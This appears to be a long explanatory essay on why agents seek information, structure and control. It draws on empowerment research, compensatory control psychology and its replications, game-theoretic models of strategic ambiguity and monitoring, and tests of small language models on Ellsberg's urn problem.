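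This may help explain why the empowerment agent in Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments didn't stop the objects. In TwoRoom and the 3D room, it looked at them somewhat more often than an agent acting at random. But Rhinehart and colleagues tested only one method, which estimated empowerment from camera images, so the result may reflect what the agent could see rather than a general feature of empowerment.

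Under some definitions, information can itself increase empowerment. Suppose someone tosses a coin and the agent may then turn it over. If the agent has to decide before the toss, the final side is random whatever it chooses. If it can look first, it can choose the final side, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues' original measure covers only sequences of actions fixed in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a "closed-loop" version, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. Under that version, an agent seeking control also has a reason to look first.

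### Making the world easier to plan in

An agent may make its surroundings more predictable even if it doesn't mind uncertainty. Suppose someone leaves their keys in one of eight equally likely places and needs 20 seconds to check each one. Finding the keys takes 90 seconds on average. Hanging them on a hook takes 15 seconds and fetching them takes 20, so using the hook saves an average of 55 seconds each time. A Bayesian agent that only wants to save time would therefore use the hook.

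Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* that researchers usually assumed agents would discover and exploit regularities in the world, but an agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create and maintain them. Hammond, Converse and Grass developed the idea in *The stabilization of environments* (1995), describing several kinds of stability. For example, people keep their socks in one drawer, eat dinner at the same time every day, make sure they don't run out of things they use often, and leave a paper on the desk so that they will see it the next morning. Sotala later argued in *Simplifying the environment* that AI systems might have a similar reason to simplify the world.

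Some of these habits deal with uncertainty without controlling anything outside the agent. One of the researchers always arrived at conferences as late as possible and left as late as possible on the last day. He could follow this plan without knowing the conference schedule, so he didn't need to look it up or change it.

Keeping the surroundings stable takes effort, and Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, discussed the trade-offs this creates for planning and learning. The effort is more worthwhile if the agent will use the same surroundings many times. It may also take less effort than building a more capable agent. Kirsh, in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, argued that because no creature can be good at every task, those that can redesign their environments have an advantage over those that can only adapt to them.

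Hospitals often control their surroundings in this way instead of gathering information. Agre and Horswill explain in *Lifeworld Analysis* that a hospital could in principle monitor every patient for infection and treat the serious cases, but instead it tries to keep germs away from all of them. Staff can't see whether an instrument is sterile, so they rely on rules about where things belong. They treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin, without testing it. They follow the rules even when there is no immediate need, and would keep washing their hands if the hospital temporarily had no patients.

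## Do people who feel uncertain or powerless seek structure and control?

People rely on lucky charms and other things that reassure them without making anything more predictable, unlike a hospital's hygiene rules, which protect patients whether or not anyone finds them reassuring. Psychologists have studied whether people do this more when they feel powerless. The results bear on whether people have a general drive to reduce uncertainty and what it would lead them to do.

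### Gods, governments and tidy kitchens

According to compensatory control theory, people need to believe that events don't happen at random. Feeling in control of their own lives can be enough to meet this need, but when that feeling weakens, they put more faith in some other source of order. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) describes several ways people do this. After losing a job, for example, someone might trust more in their own abilities, rely on the government for help, or look for rules about what gets people hired. They might also tidy the kitchen, since the theory predicts a preference for simple, clear arrangements even in areas unrelated to the loss of control.

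*God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reported the first experiments. In one, participants wrote about a pleasant recent event that they had controlled either completely or not at all. Those who recalled having no control expressed more belief in a God who controls events, but no more belief in a God who created the world. In another experiment, a similar threat made people defend their political system more strongly. The theory also implies that one source of order can replace another. Consistent with this, people's illusory sense of personal control rose when the experimenters challenged the usefulness of outside systems.

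Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, proposed that people who can't gain control will see patterns that don't exist. They gave some participants a puzzle with random feedback that didn't depend on their answers. The researchers then showed them 12 grainy pictures whose images had been removed. These participants saw images in 5.2 of the pictures on average, compared with 3.5 for people who got no feedback. In another experiment, people who recalled a situation they couldn't control were more likely to think that knocking on wood before a meeting had helped it go well.

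False patterns also affected an investment choice. Participants read 16 positive and 8 negative statements about company A, and 8 positive and 4 negative ones about company B. The proportions were the same, but people who had read that the market was volatile remembered an average of 5.0 negative statements about B, while those who had read that it was stable remembered 3.9. In the volatile-market group, 25 percent chose to invest in B, compared with 58 percent in the stable-market group.

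These experiments were small, with about 25 to 50 participants each. Whitson and Galinsky argued that small samples can detect only large effects, so their significant results were convincing, especially as they all pointed the same way. But in a small sample, a modest effect reaches significance only when chance inflates it, so the significant results exaggerate its size. The p-values for the main comparisons all fell between 0.02 and 0.09. If each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold of 0.05, more than half of the p-values should have been below 0.01.

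### Larger samples

*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments in which making people feel less in control had no overall effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to perceive living agents that aren't there.

Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the experiment on belief in God. Kay was a co-author, and the team published its analysis plan in advance. The original experiment had only nine people per group, which gave it at most a 17 percent chance of detecting an effect the size later studies suggested. The replication had 829 participants. On a seven-point scale, Dutch participants who recalled having no control rated their belief in a controlling God at 2.55 on average, and those who recalled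 having control rated it at 2.76. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20, respectively. The Dutch results were about 5 times more likely, and the American results about 11 times more likely, if the recall task had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

The task also did not change how much control people felt they had over their lives. Participants had followed the instructions, since they rated their control over the recalled event much lower when they were asked for an uncontrollable one. But one person recalled a neighbour paying for dinner, which is unlikely to have felt threatening. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the recall task does not lower people's sense of control, but weaker evidence against the theory.

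*Lacking Control* found that a lack of control made people see more false patterns in unpleasant situations but fewer in pleasant ones. This could explain why pleasant memories had no effect in the replication, but the original experiment used pleasant memories too. Joris Lammers and colleagues also defended such memory tasks in 2017, arguing that they fail when people struggle to think of a suitable memory. Hoogeveen and colleagues excluded people who couldn't think of one and still found no effect.

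According to a related theory, people who feel powerless regain control by acting as members of a group. In *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*, Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026) tested whether such people become better at remembering their group's norms. Their five studies produced no convincing evidence of this. In the first, most participants remembered nearly all the norms, so there was little room for improvement.

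### What is left of the theory

The 2015 review by Landau and colleagues combined 55 experiments and found that threats to control increased the preference for structure by about half a standard deviation. Van Elk and Lodder reanalysed these experiments and found strong signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished. Their corrected estimate was 0.38 standard deviations. The effect is still real if the correction is adequate, but no correction can fully recover unreported results.

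The evidence is weaker for conspiracy beliefs. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined published and unpublished studies and found that lack of control had an effect of −0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. *Reasons to believe*, which covers 279 studies with 137,406 participants, found a correlation of 0.16 between conspiracy beliefs and a broader set of "existential" motives, including the wish to feel safe. The motives it examined were generally less strongly linked to conspiracy beliefs in experiments than in surveys, but the links remained.

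The correlation between feeling powerless and holding such beliefs has held up better than the claim that one causes the other. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, but the correlation was only −0.14, and they found none among the Dutch. Even the American result could reflect the opposite effect, since believing that God controls everything may make people feel less in control.

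Real events can be more threatening than laboratory tasks. *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2022) found that people on the losing side of a referendum became more inclined to believe in conspiracies, and that tornado victims became more inclined to believe in conspiracies about the weather. Changes in the victims' sense of control predicted the changes in their beliefs. This fits the theory, but a tornado also causes grief and anger and gives its victims a new reason to read about the weather, any of which might help explain why their beliefs changed.

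Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Financial Scarcity and Perceived Control Across 51 Societies*, surveyed 12,779 people. Those who felt short of money generally felt less in control, with an average correlation of −0.18, but the relationship was weaker in countries with worse welfare provision and institutions. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. If governments can substitute for personal control, being short of money should reduce people's sense of control less where institutions are good. One possible reason for the result is that people compare themselves with those around them, and being poor may feel less like a personal failure where many others are poor. The survey measured each person only once, so it can't show what would happen if a country's institutions improved.

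### Different ways of disliking uncertainty

Psychologists use several questionnaires to measure how people feel about uncertainty and control, whereas economists measure ambiguity aversion from choices between bets.

| Trait | How researchers measure it | What a high score means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intolerance of uncertainty | Agreement with statements about being upset by unforeseen events or unable to act when in doubt | Not knowing is distressing |
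| Need for closure | Agreement with statements about wanting order, predictability and quick decisions | A definite answer is better than none |
| Desire for control | Agreement with statements about wanting to make one's own decisions | Being in charge matters |
| Ambiguity aversion | Choices between bets with known and unknown odds | Known odds are worth paying for |

None of these traits implies a constant demand for information. A widely used short scale for intolerance of uncertainty, published by Nicholas Carleton and colleagues in 2007, has separate sets of items for wanting to know what will happen and for being paralysed by doubt. Wanting to know should make people look for information, but paralysis could stop them from doing anything. In 1996, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described need for closure as a tendency to "seize" on early information to reach a conclusion and then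 "freeze", ignoring later information that might unsettle it. Someone with a strong need for closure might eagerly read one review of a restaurant and then refuse to read another.

The questionnaires overlap, partly because several include questions about predictability. Evidence also suggests that wanting structure makes a loss of control feel worse. In three studies, *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control* found that people who scored high on need for structure rated losses of control as more important and more negative than others did, but rated experiences of having control no differently.

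Questionnaires are poor substitutes for bets in measuring ambiguity aversion. In 2009, Lex Borghans and colleagues found that psychological traits explained some of the differences in people's risk aversion but none in their ambiguity aversion. They mostly measured broad personality traits, so a more specific questionnaire might do better. In 2011, Christian Luhmann and colleagues had people choose between a small, less likely reward immediately and a larger, more likely one after a wait. People with a high intolerance of uncertainty more often took the immediate reward. They accepted worse odds to spend less time not knowing, so their dislike of uncertainty isn't the same as a preference for safer bets.

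### Curiosity, and not wanting to know

George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity comes from an information gap, which is a question that a person is aware of and can't yet answer. The gap is unpleasant, so people will seek an answer even if they have no use for it. Russell Golman and Loewenstein later turned this idea into a model of when people want information. In a simplified form, the value of a person's state of mind is

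sum over questions of attention × [average pleasantness of the possible answers − entropy]

Entropy is the person's uncertainty about the answer. Attention depends on how important a question is and on what has brought it to mind.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they have an illness. Being ill has a pleasantness of −3 and being well 0. The entropy is 0.47 bits, so with an attention of 1 the person's state of mind is worth −0.3 − 0.47 = −0.77. If a test gives the answer and attention stays the same, the average value rises to −0.3, because the uncertainty is gone. But bad news is hard to stop thinking about. If it raises attention to 5, the average value after the test is 0.1 × 5 × (−3) = −1.5, and the person would rather not know. They could do better still by not thinking about the illness at all, which would reduce attention and discomfort to zero while leaving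 the entropy at 0.47 bits.

Golman, Nikolos Gurney and Loewenstein applied the model to Ellsberg's urns in *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* (2021). A bet on the unknown urn draws attention to what the urn contains as well as which ball will come out. If people find it unpleasant to think about the urn's contents, they avoid the bet. If they find it pleasant, they may prefer the unknown odds. In two tests, people wagered more on events that they enjoyed thinking about. In this model, ambiguity aversion is a dislike of thinking about certain questions, and people can avoid the discomfort by finding the answer or by thinking about something else.

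### Paying to decide for oneself

People sometimes keep control even when they expect to earn more by giving it up. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Participants had separately estimated how likely each was, so the researchers could tell which bet would earn more by the participant's own estimate. To maximize their expected earnings, participants should have bet on themselves 56 percent of the time, but they did so 65 percent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control. Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because it would have affected their estimates as well.

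In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let participants make a decision themselves or delegate it to someone with partly conflicting interests. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before delegating. At that level, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive. The researchers then presented the two options as plain lotteries with the same payoffs and probabilities, and asked participants to price each one. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched delegation about 17 percent more, so they had been giving up better prospects to make the decision themselves.

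Both experiments show that people value deciding, but not that they value it because it reduces uncertainty. Someone who bets on their own quiz answer still doesn't know whether it is right. The lotteries had known odds, so a dislike of ambiguity can't explain their prices. People could also want to decide out of pride, or to avoid depending on someone they don't trust.

People may also choose for themselves because they think choosing improves their luck. Ellen Langer argued in 1975 that choosing gives people this belief, because those who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) points out that they may instead have liked the ticket they picked, or feared the regret of giving up a winner. Other illusions of control may come from ordinary learning. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*,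 people often reported causing events they hadn't affected, but mostly when their actions and the events happened to coincide. Simulations showed that sensitivity to such coincidences can produce the illusion without any wish to be in control.

### When stress is highest

Researchers can measure stress without relying on what people say about their beliefs. De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, had participants learn how likely different images were to precede an electric shock. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's uncertainty as they learned. The participants' reported stress, pupil size and sweating all tracked what the researchers call irreducible uncertainty, which is highest, at one bit, when a person thinks the chance of a shock is 50 percent. It falls to 0.47 bits when the person puts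 the chance at 90 percent, even though they then expect more pain.

This is evidence that uncertainty itself is unpleasant, but the uncertainty here is risk, which remains after a person has learned the odds. Learning the odds could even increase it, for example if someone expected the balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn to be mostly red, then counted them and found equal numbers of each color. So a person who wanted only to relieve this stress would sometimes have no reason to learn the odds, but would benefit from anything that made the shock certain or impossible.

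Feeling in control also seems to reduce stress. In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, 473 people reported their stress at four points during an experiment. A sense of control 10 points higher was associated with 1.3 points less stress, after adjusting for how difficult people found the task. The effect of difficulty was about three times as large. Whitson and Galinsky also mention earlier work in which people who merely believed they could shorten painful shocks were less agitated by them.

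### Feeling certain without knowing more

Much of this evidence concerns the feeling of uncertainty, which people can change without learning or controlling anything. It therefore doesn't show that a drive to reduce uncertainty leads people to gather information and take control. In Whitson and Galinsky's last experiment, some people who had recalled lacking control answered a questionnaire about a value that was important to them before they looked at the grainy pictures. The questionnaire gave them no information about the pictures and no more power over the situation they had recalled, yet they saw false images in 3.2 of the pictures, about the same as people who hadn't recalled anything. People who had recalled lacking control but didn't get to answer questions about an important value saw false images in 5.4.

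A false belief can even make the world more surprising. Suppose someone betting on a fair coin believes that a lucky shirt gives them a 90 percent chance of winning. By their own estimate, their uncertainty about each toss falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. But they still lose half the time, and each loss now brings 3.3 bits of surprise, so their average surprise per toss rises from 1 bit to 1.7 bits. An agent that kept a record of its surprise, as SMiRL does, would therefore have reason to drop the belief, while a person who wants to feel certain before the toss has reason to keep it, at least until the losses become hard to ignore.

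Beliefs that relieve a feeling of powerlessness can also reduce the demand for real control. Compensatory control theory treats personal control and faith in outside order as substitutes, so someone who trusts that God or the government is in control should feel less need to act. Similarly, someone who believes a lucky shirt will help them win a bet on a coin toss has less reason to pay for information about the coin, or for a coin with better odds. The experiments on compensatory control mostly measured beliefs and preferences, so they don't show which of these options people would choose if offered them together. A more direct test would make people feel powerless and then let them spend money on learning the odds, on changing them, or on a ritual that does neither.

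## Does uncertainty about other agents create a demand for monitoring?

An agent facing unknown odds can look for information or walk away. When the odds concern another person's behaviour, it can also watch the person, ask for a binding promise, or arrange matters so that the person's choice makes less difference. Game theorists call this uncertainty about another agent's behaviour strategic ambiguity. The rules of a game don't settle it because, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains, players' beliefs about each other depend on things the rules leave out, such as past experience, earlier conversations and cultural norms.

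### Watching a partner or binding one

Suppose someone can cooperate with a partner on a project or act alone. Cooperating pays 10 if the partner cooperates too and 0 if not, while acting alone pays 4 either way. A maxmin agent thinks the chance that the partner will cooperate is between 0.2 and 0.9. A Bayesian agent puts it at 0.55.

| Option | Value to the maxmin agent | Value to the Bayesian agent |
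| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate without looking | 2 | 5.5 |
| Act alone | 4 | 4 |
| See the partner's move, then choose | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Get a binding promise, then cooperate | 10 | 10 |

With neither monitoring nor the promise, the maxmin agent acts alone and the Bayesian agent cooperates. Seeing the partner's move first is therefore worth 1.2 to the maxmin agent and 1.8 to the Bayesian agent. The promise is worth 6 to the maxmin agent and 4.5 to the Bayesian agent. In this example, ambiguity aversion raises the demand for commitment but lowers the demand for monitoring. Monitoring is worth less to the maxmin agent because it can fall back on a safe alternative, like the sure $40 in the earlier example.

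These figures assume that the partner behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If being watched makes the partner more reliable, monitoring becomes a form of control. For example, if monitoring raised the range to between 0.6 and 0.9 and the Bayesian agent's estimate to 0.75, it would now be worth more to the ambiguity-averse maxmin agent (3.6) than to the Bayesian agent (3).

### Equilibrium with doubts

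In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of game theory, each player predicts the others' choices correctly and makes the best choice in response. If nobody randomizes, players have no reason to monitor each other, since they would only confirm what they already believe. To allow for ambiguity, theorists had to let players make predictions without being fully confident in them.

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, give a simple version. Each player has a prediction π of what the other will do but doesn't fully rely on it, and values a move at

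λ × best payoff + γ × worst payoff + (1 − λ − γ) × expected payoff under π

The weights λ and γ measure the player's optimism and pessimism. In equilibrium, π can give positive probability only to moves that are best for the other player, given that player's own doubtful beliefs. A player with no optimism applies the maxmin rule to a set of distributions around π.

Suppose both people in the joint project face the same payoffs. There are two Nash equilibria without randomizing, one in which both cooperate and one in which both act alone. If each has a pessimism of 0.5 and no optimism, both still cooperate when they expect the other to, and each values doing so at 5. Seeing the other's move first would raise that value to 7, so each would give up as much as 2 of their payoff to check on a partner who was going to cooperate anyway. Once pessimism exceeds 0.6, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.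 Both act alone and expect the other to do the same, so watching is worth nothing, as in Nash equilibrium. Strategic ambiguity can therefore create a demand for monitoring that Nash equilibrium lacks, as long as the players aren't so pessimistic that they stop cooperating.

Optimism has the opposite effect. If it exceeds 0.4, acting alone is no longer an equilibrium, because the hope of getting 10 outweighs the sure 4. Eichberger and colleagues use a related model to study peace negotiations. They quote the former Irish prime minister Garret FitzGerald, who believed that ambiguity had been essential to the peace process in Northern Ireland.

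Dow and Werlang had earlier proved, in *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, that two-player games have equilibria of this general kind however great the uncertainty. They also found that players may choose the cautious, maxmin option even when no belief about a rational opponent would justify it. For instance, if the partner in the joint project gains by cooperating whatever the player does, then under ordinary game theory the player should cooperate too, but a player with a pessimism above 0.6 still acts alone.

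Dow and Werlang's other main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two people play it twice, the standard argument works backwards from the second round. Both will defect then, so neither has anything to gain by cooperating in the first. Dow and Werlang show that this argument can fail when the players are uncertain about each other. Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, argue that attitudes to strategic ambiguity could also explain some of the ways people depart from Nash equilibrium in laboratory experiments.

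Learning the facts of a situation may not remove this ambiguity. In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), players who follow the maxmin rule receive noisy private signals about the state of the world before deciding whether to act. Each has to consider how the others will respond to their signals, which amplifies the effect of the original ambiguity. An investor who has researched a project thoroughly may still hold back for fear that other investors will.

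### Do people dislike depending on others?

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other gamble. Participants could take $10 for sure or accept a gamble that paid $15 or $8. In one version, a lottery decided the outcome. In the trust version, a second person chose the outcome and received $15 for being trustworthy or $22 for being selfish. A third version used a lottery but gave a passive second person the same payoffs as in the trust version.

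Participants stated the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would accept the gamble. They didn't know the actual chance. It was 29 percent in every version, the share of second players who chose to be trustworthy. Someone who cared only about average earnings would also have named about 29 percent. The mean answers were 37 percent for the plain lottery, 32 percent for the lottery with a passive second person, and 54 percent for trust.

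Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to betrayal aversion, a dislike of losing money because someone let you down, beyond the dislike of the loss itself. A risk-neutral person who demands a 54 percent chance is treating a betrayal that leaves them with $8 as if it left them with about $4.10. *Betrayal Aversion*, a later paper by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States also generally demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery.

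A dislike of giving up control would produce the same gap. On that reading, participants acted as if letting someone else decide cost them about $1.50, whatever the outcome. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge this possibility but prefer their own explanation, because in other experiments employers pay to punish workers who shirk after receiving a generous wage. Those results show that people resent betrayal, but not how much of this gap is due to resentment.

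Ambiguity could also explain the gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method was supposed to rule it out, since the lowest chance a person would accept shouldn't depend on what they believe the actual chance to be. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, reply that this holds only for people who consider each possible chance separately. Participants had to name a threshold before they knew the chance, and probably thought about how likely they were to receive each of the three possible amounts. They didn't know any of these likelihoods. A high threshold makes the sure $10 more likely, which an ambiguity-averse person might want even without fearing betrayal. But the chance in the lottery versions was unknown too, so ambiguity can explain the gap only if people's beliefs or attitudes differ when the unknown odds concern a person.

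Li and colleagues therefore measured these attitudes directly, in 248 students. One group bet on the marking of a card from a deck of unknown composition. Another bet on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and a third on which of three ways of dividing money a partner would choose in a trust game. For each bet, the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered equally attractive. For an ambiguity-averse person, the matching chances for an event and its opposite add up to less than 1. The average shortfall was 0.07 for the cards, 0.01 for the snacks and −0.05 for the trust game, and only the shortfall for the cards differed significantly from zero.

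So the students were averse to unknown cards but not, on average, to unknown people, and the chance of betrayal did not change this. They may have felt more competent to judge a fellow student than a deck somebody else had marked. Li and colleagues add that Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, found no betrayal aversion when the odds were known. The trust game made students less sensitive to differences in likelihood, as if every chance were closer to even than it was. People who judge chances this way will trust too readily when few others are trustworthy and too reluctantly when most are.

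The bets were a limited test of betrayal aversion because they could miss distress that people feel only when someone has exploited their trust. No bet required the student to trust the partner first, and a student who bet that the partner would be selfish won money if they were right. The averages also don't show how people differ. Li and colleagues report that in their earlier 2019 study of the same game, the more ambiguity-averse participants were less willing to trust.

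These experiments show that some people avoid depending on strangers, but they don't measure the demand for monitoring, because participants had no way to check on the other person or hold them to a promise.

### Contracts that need less watching

Firms often deal with uncertainty about each other by writing contracts. A complete contract specifies what happens in every circumstance, but many real contracts leave much out. In 1998, Sujoy Mukerji showed that ambiguity aversion could explain these gaps when two firms have to invest before they trade with each other.

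As a simplified example, suppose a joint venture will earn 10 in either of two circumstances, each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. To reward both firms for investing, a contract might give all the money to the supplier in one circumstance and to the buyer in the other. Each maxmin firm assumes that the circumstance favouring the other has a probability of 0.7, so it values its own side at 3. Together they value the contract at 6, although it will certainly pay out 10. If they instead split the money equally in both circumstances, each side is worth 5. Two Bayesian firms that considered the circumstances equally likely would together value either contract at 10.

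The equal split also requires less monitoring, because nobody has to establish which circumstance occurred, but it weakens the incentives to invest. Mukerji suggested that firms in this position might merge instead, which would replace the contract between them with common ownership.

Gabriel Carroll studied ambiguity about what a manager can do. In his 2015 model, an owner knows some of the actions open to the manager but suspects there are others, and chooses the contract with the highest guaranteed profit. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the owner more than paying the manager a fixed share of the output.

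Suppose the owner knows one way of working that yields 100 on average and costs the manager effort worth 25. If the manager receives half the output, this option leaves them with 50 − 25 = 25 on average. The manager will choose an unknown alternative only if it leaves them with at least as much. Because the cost of effort can't be negative, the manager's half of the alternative's output must average at least 25, and so must the owner's. The owner is therefore sure of an average profit of at least 25 without monitoring the manager.

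The owner might still want to monitor the manager. An owner who was certain that the manager's only alternative was to do nothing could offer a quarter of the output, or 25, which would just cover the effort, and keep 75, so monitoring would add nothing. Carroll's cautious owner cannot count on any profit from that offer, because the manager might know an effortless way to produce nothing. If this owner could observe the manager and pay 25 only for the known action, the guaranteed profit would rise from 25 to 75, so monitoring is worth up to 50. Monitoring has this value because the owner can refuse to pay after seeing the manager do something else.

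### The hidden costs of control

Employees may respond badly to an employer who limits their choices. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent had 120 points and could give some of them to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum amount or let the agent choose freely. The size of the minimum varied between groups.

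| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The minimum forced selfish agents to give something, but other agents gave less when the principal imposed it, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. The loss outweighed the gain when the minimum was 5 or 10. Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since 71 percent left the agent free when they could have imposed a minimum of 10. Agents also gave more when the rules of the experiment fixed the minimum than when a principal chose to impose it, which supports the idea that they were reacting to distrust.

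Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants, and published the results in 2012. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine its benefit. The finding that some people resent control is therefore much more secure than the original finding that control backfires overall.

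A principal who follows the maxmin rule and thinks the agent might give nothing will impose the minimum even at the original study's estimates. A minimum of 10 raises the principal's worst case from 0 to 20 points, although it lowers the average from 46 to 35. The principal also never finds out what the agent would have given freely, just as the maxmin commuter never found out how long the bus took. Ambiguity aversion can therefore sustain control that lowers the principal's average earnings.

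### When it pays to be unpredictable

The demand for monitoring also depends on whether the other side is willing to be understood. In the example of the politician and the voter, the politician gained by revealing the state of the world in a code the voter couldn't read. In this theory of ambiguous persuasion, which Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li introduced in 2019, the politician has to give up control over the code, for example by letting a third party choose it. Otherwise the voter could work out the code from what the politician wants.

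Cheng explains how a less ambiguity-averse sender can sometimes gain even when the receiver keeps to the plan made beforehand. Suppose the sender gets 10 if the receiver takes one action and 0 if they take another, and the best ordinary experiment leads to each action half the time. The sender announces that the experiment may instead be one that produces the favourable message 55 percent of the time. The receiver plans for the experiment that is worse for them, which is the original one, so their plan doesn't change. A sender who gives equal weight to the best and worst cases now values the arrangement at 5.25 instead of 5. If the receiver had known the second experiment was in use, they would have changed their plan, and the sender would have lost the advantage.

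An organisation that monitors others can benefit from ambiguity too. In *The Fog of Fraud* (2013), Matthias Lang and Achim Wambach asked why insurers publish so little about how they detect false claims, when a public commitment to investigate should deter fraud. Suppose a false claim gains the claimant 100 if nobody investigates and costs 300 if somebody does. A claimant who knows the odds will cheat unless the insurer investigates at least 25 percent of claims. If claimants know only that the rate is between 5 and 30 percent, a maxmin claimant, who judges each option by its worst case, won't cheat even if the true rate is only 5 percent. A Bayesian claimant who assumes the middle of the range will still cheat. An insurer can therefore investigate fewer claims if it keeps ambiguity-averse customers uncertain, and would have to investigate more if it published its true rate.

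Competing firms can benefit from uncertainty about each other. Eichberger and colleagues show that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, pessimism raises prices, because each firm fears that its rival will produce a lot and so produces less itself. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If each instead gives half the weight in its decision to the possibility that the other will make 8 units, each makes 3.2 units and earns 17.9.

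Each firm would gain by secretly monitoring the other. If one learned that its rival would make 3.2 units, it could make 4.4 and earn 19.4. But if both could predict each other with confidence, they would return to making 4 units and earning 16, which is less than each earns when neither can monitor the other.

In all of these cases, the unpredictable party benefits when the other side plays safe, whether by keeping the status quo, filing an honest claim or producing less. But a partner in the joint project who needs the other person's cooperation is worse off when that person plays safe, because a maxmin agent that can't predict its partner will act alone. That partner has good reason to make the binding promise unasked, and to accept monitoring if they can't make one.

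## Are today's language models averse to ambiguity, and do they seek information?

Researchers can put Ellsberg's question to a language model as easily as to a person, and can repeat it hundreds of times. They seem to have tested mostly small or older models. There appears to be no published Ellsberg test of the leading models of 2026, so the evidence on how those models respond to unknown odds is indirect.

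### Choosing between the urns

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a bet on either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. The models included Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, which anyone can download. Most chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time. Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B chose it less often when their internal activity was steered towards sadness.

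*Sparks of Rationality* describes this aversion as far stronger than is typical in people. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed 39 Ellsberg experiments in 2015, and *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) gives their median result as 59 percent of subjects averse to ambiguity. But that is a share of people, while the figure for a model is a share of repeated answers from one system. Someone with only a slight preference for the known urn could also choose it a hundred times out of a hundred. To measure how strong the preference is, researchers would have to make the known urn worse, as Kuzmics and colleagues did with their 49 white balls, and find when the model switches. They would also need to check, as Ellsberg did, that the model prefers the known urn whichever colour it bets on.

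Some small models may have no stable attitude to measure. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fitted a standard model of human choice to language models' decisions about lotteries with stated odds. Llama-3.1-8B and a small Qwen model gave irregular results, and the paper warns against treating such choices as evidence of a real preference.

### Remembering the textbook answer

Ellsberg's urns appear in textbooks, lecture notes and many papers, usually with the answer most people give. Language models learn from such text, so a model may choose the known urn because it is repeating that answer. This would also explain why models are more unanimous than people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks models to explain their answers to its questions, including one that Ellsberg designed, but the explanations don't help much in detecting repetition, because a model that has learned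 the usual answer has probably learned the usual explanation too.

A better approach is to change the problem so that the remembered answer no longer fits. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with another famous puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin repeatedly and the prize doubles with each toss until the run ends. The game's average payoff is infinite, but people will pay only a modest sum to play. The paper tests whether models that offer similar sums still behave coherently when the game's structure changes.

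Researchers could easily alter Ellsberg's problem in the same way. They could replace the urns with two suppliers, one known to deliver half its orders on time and one with no record. A model that had only memorized "people choose the known urn" might then show no preference. Researchers could also keep the urns but lower the known chance of winning to one in ten, where many people prefer the unknown odds. The same model would probably still choose the known urn.

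### What current models do with known odds

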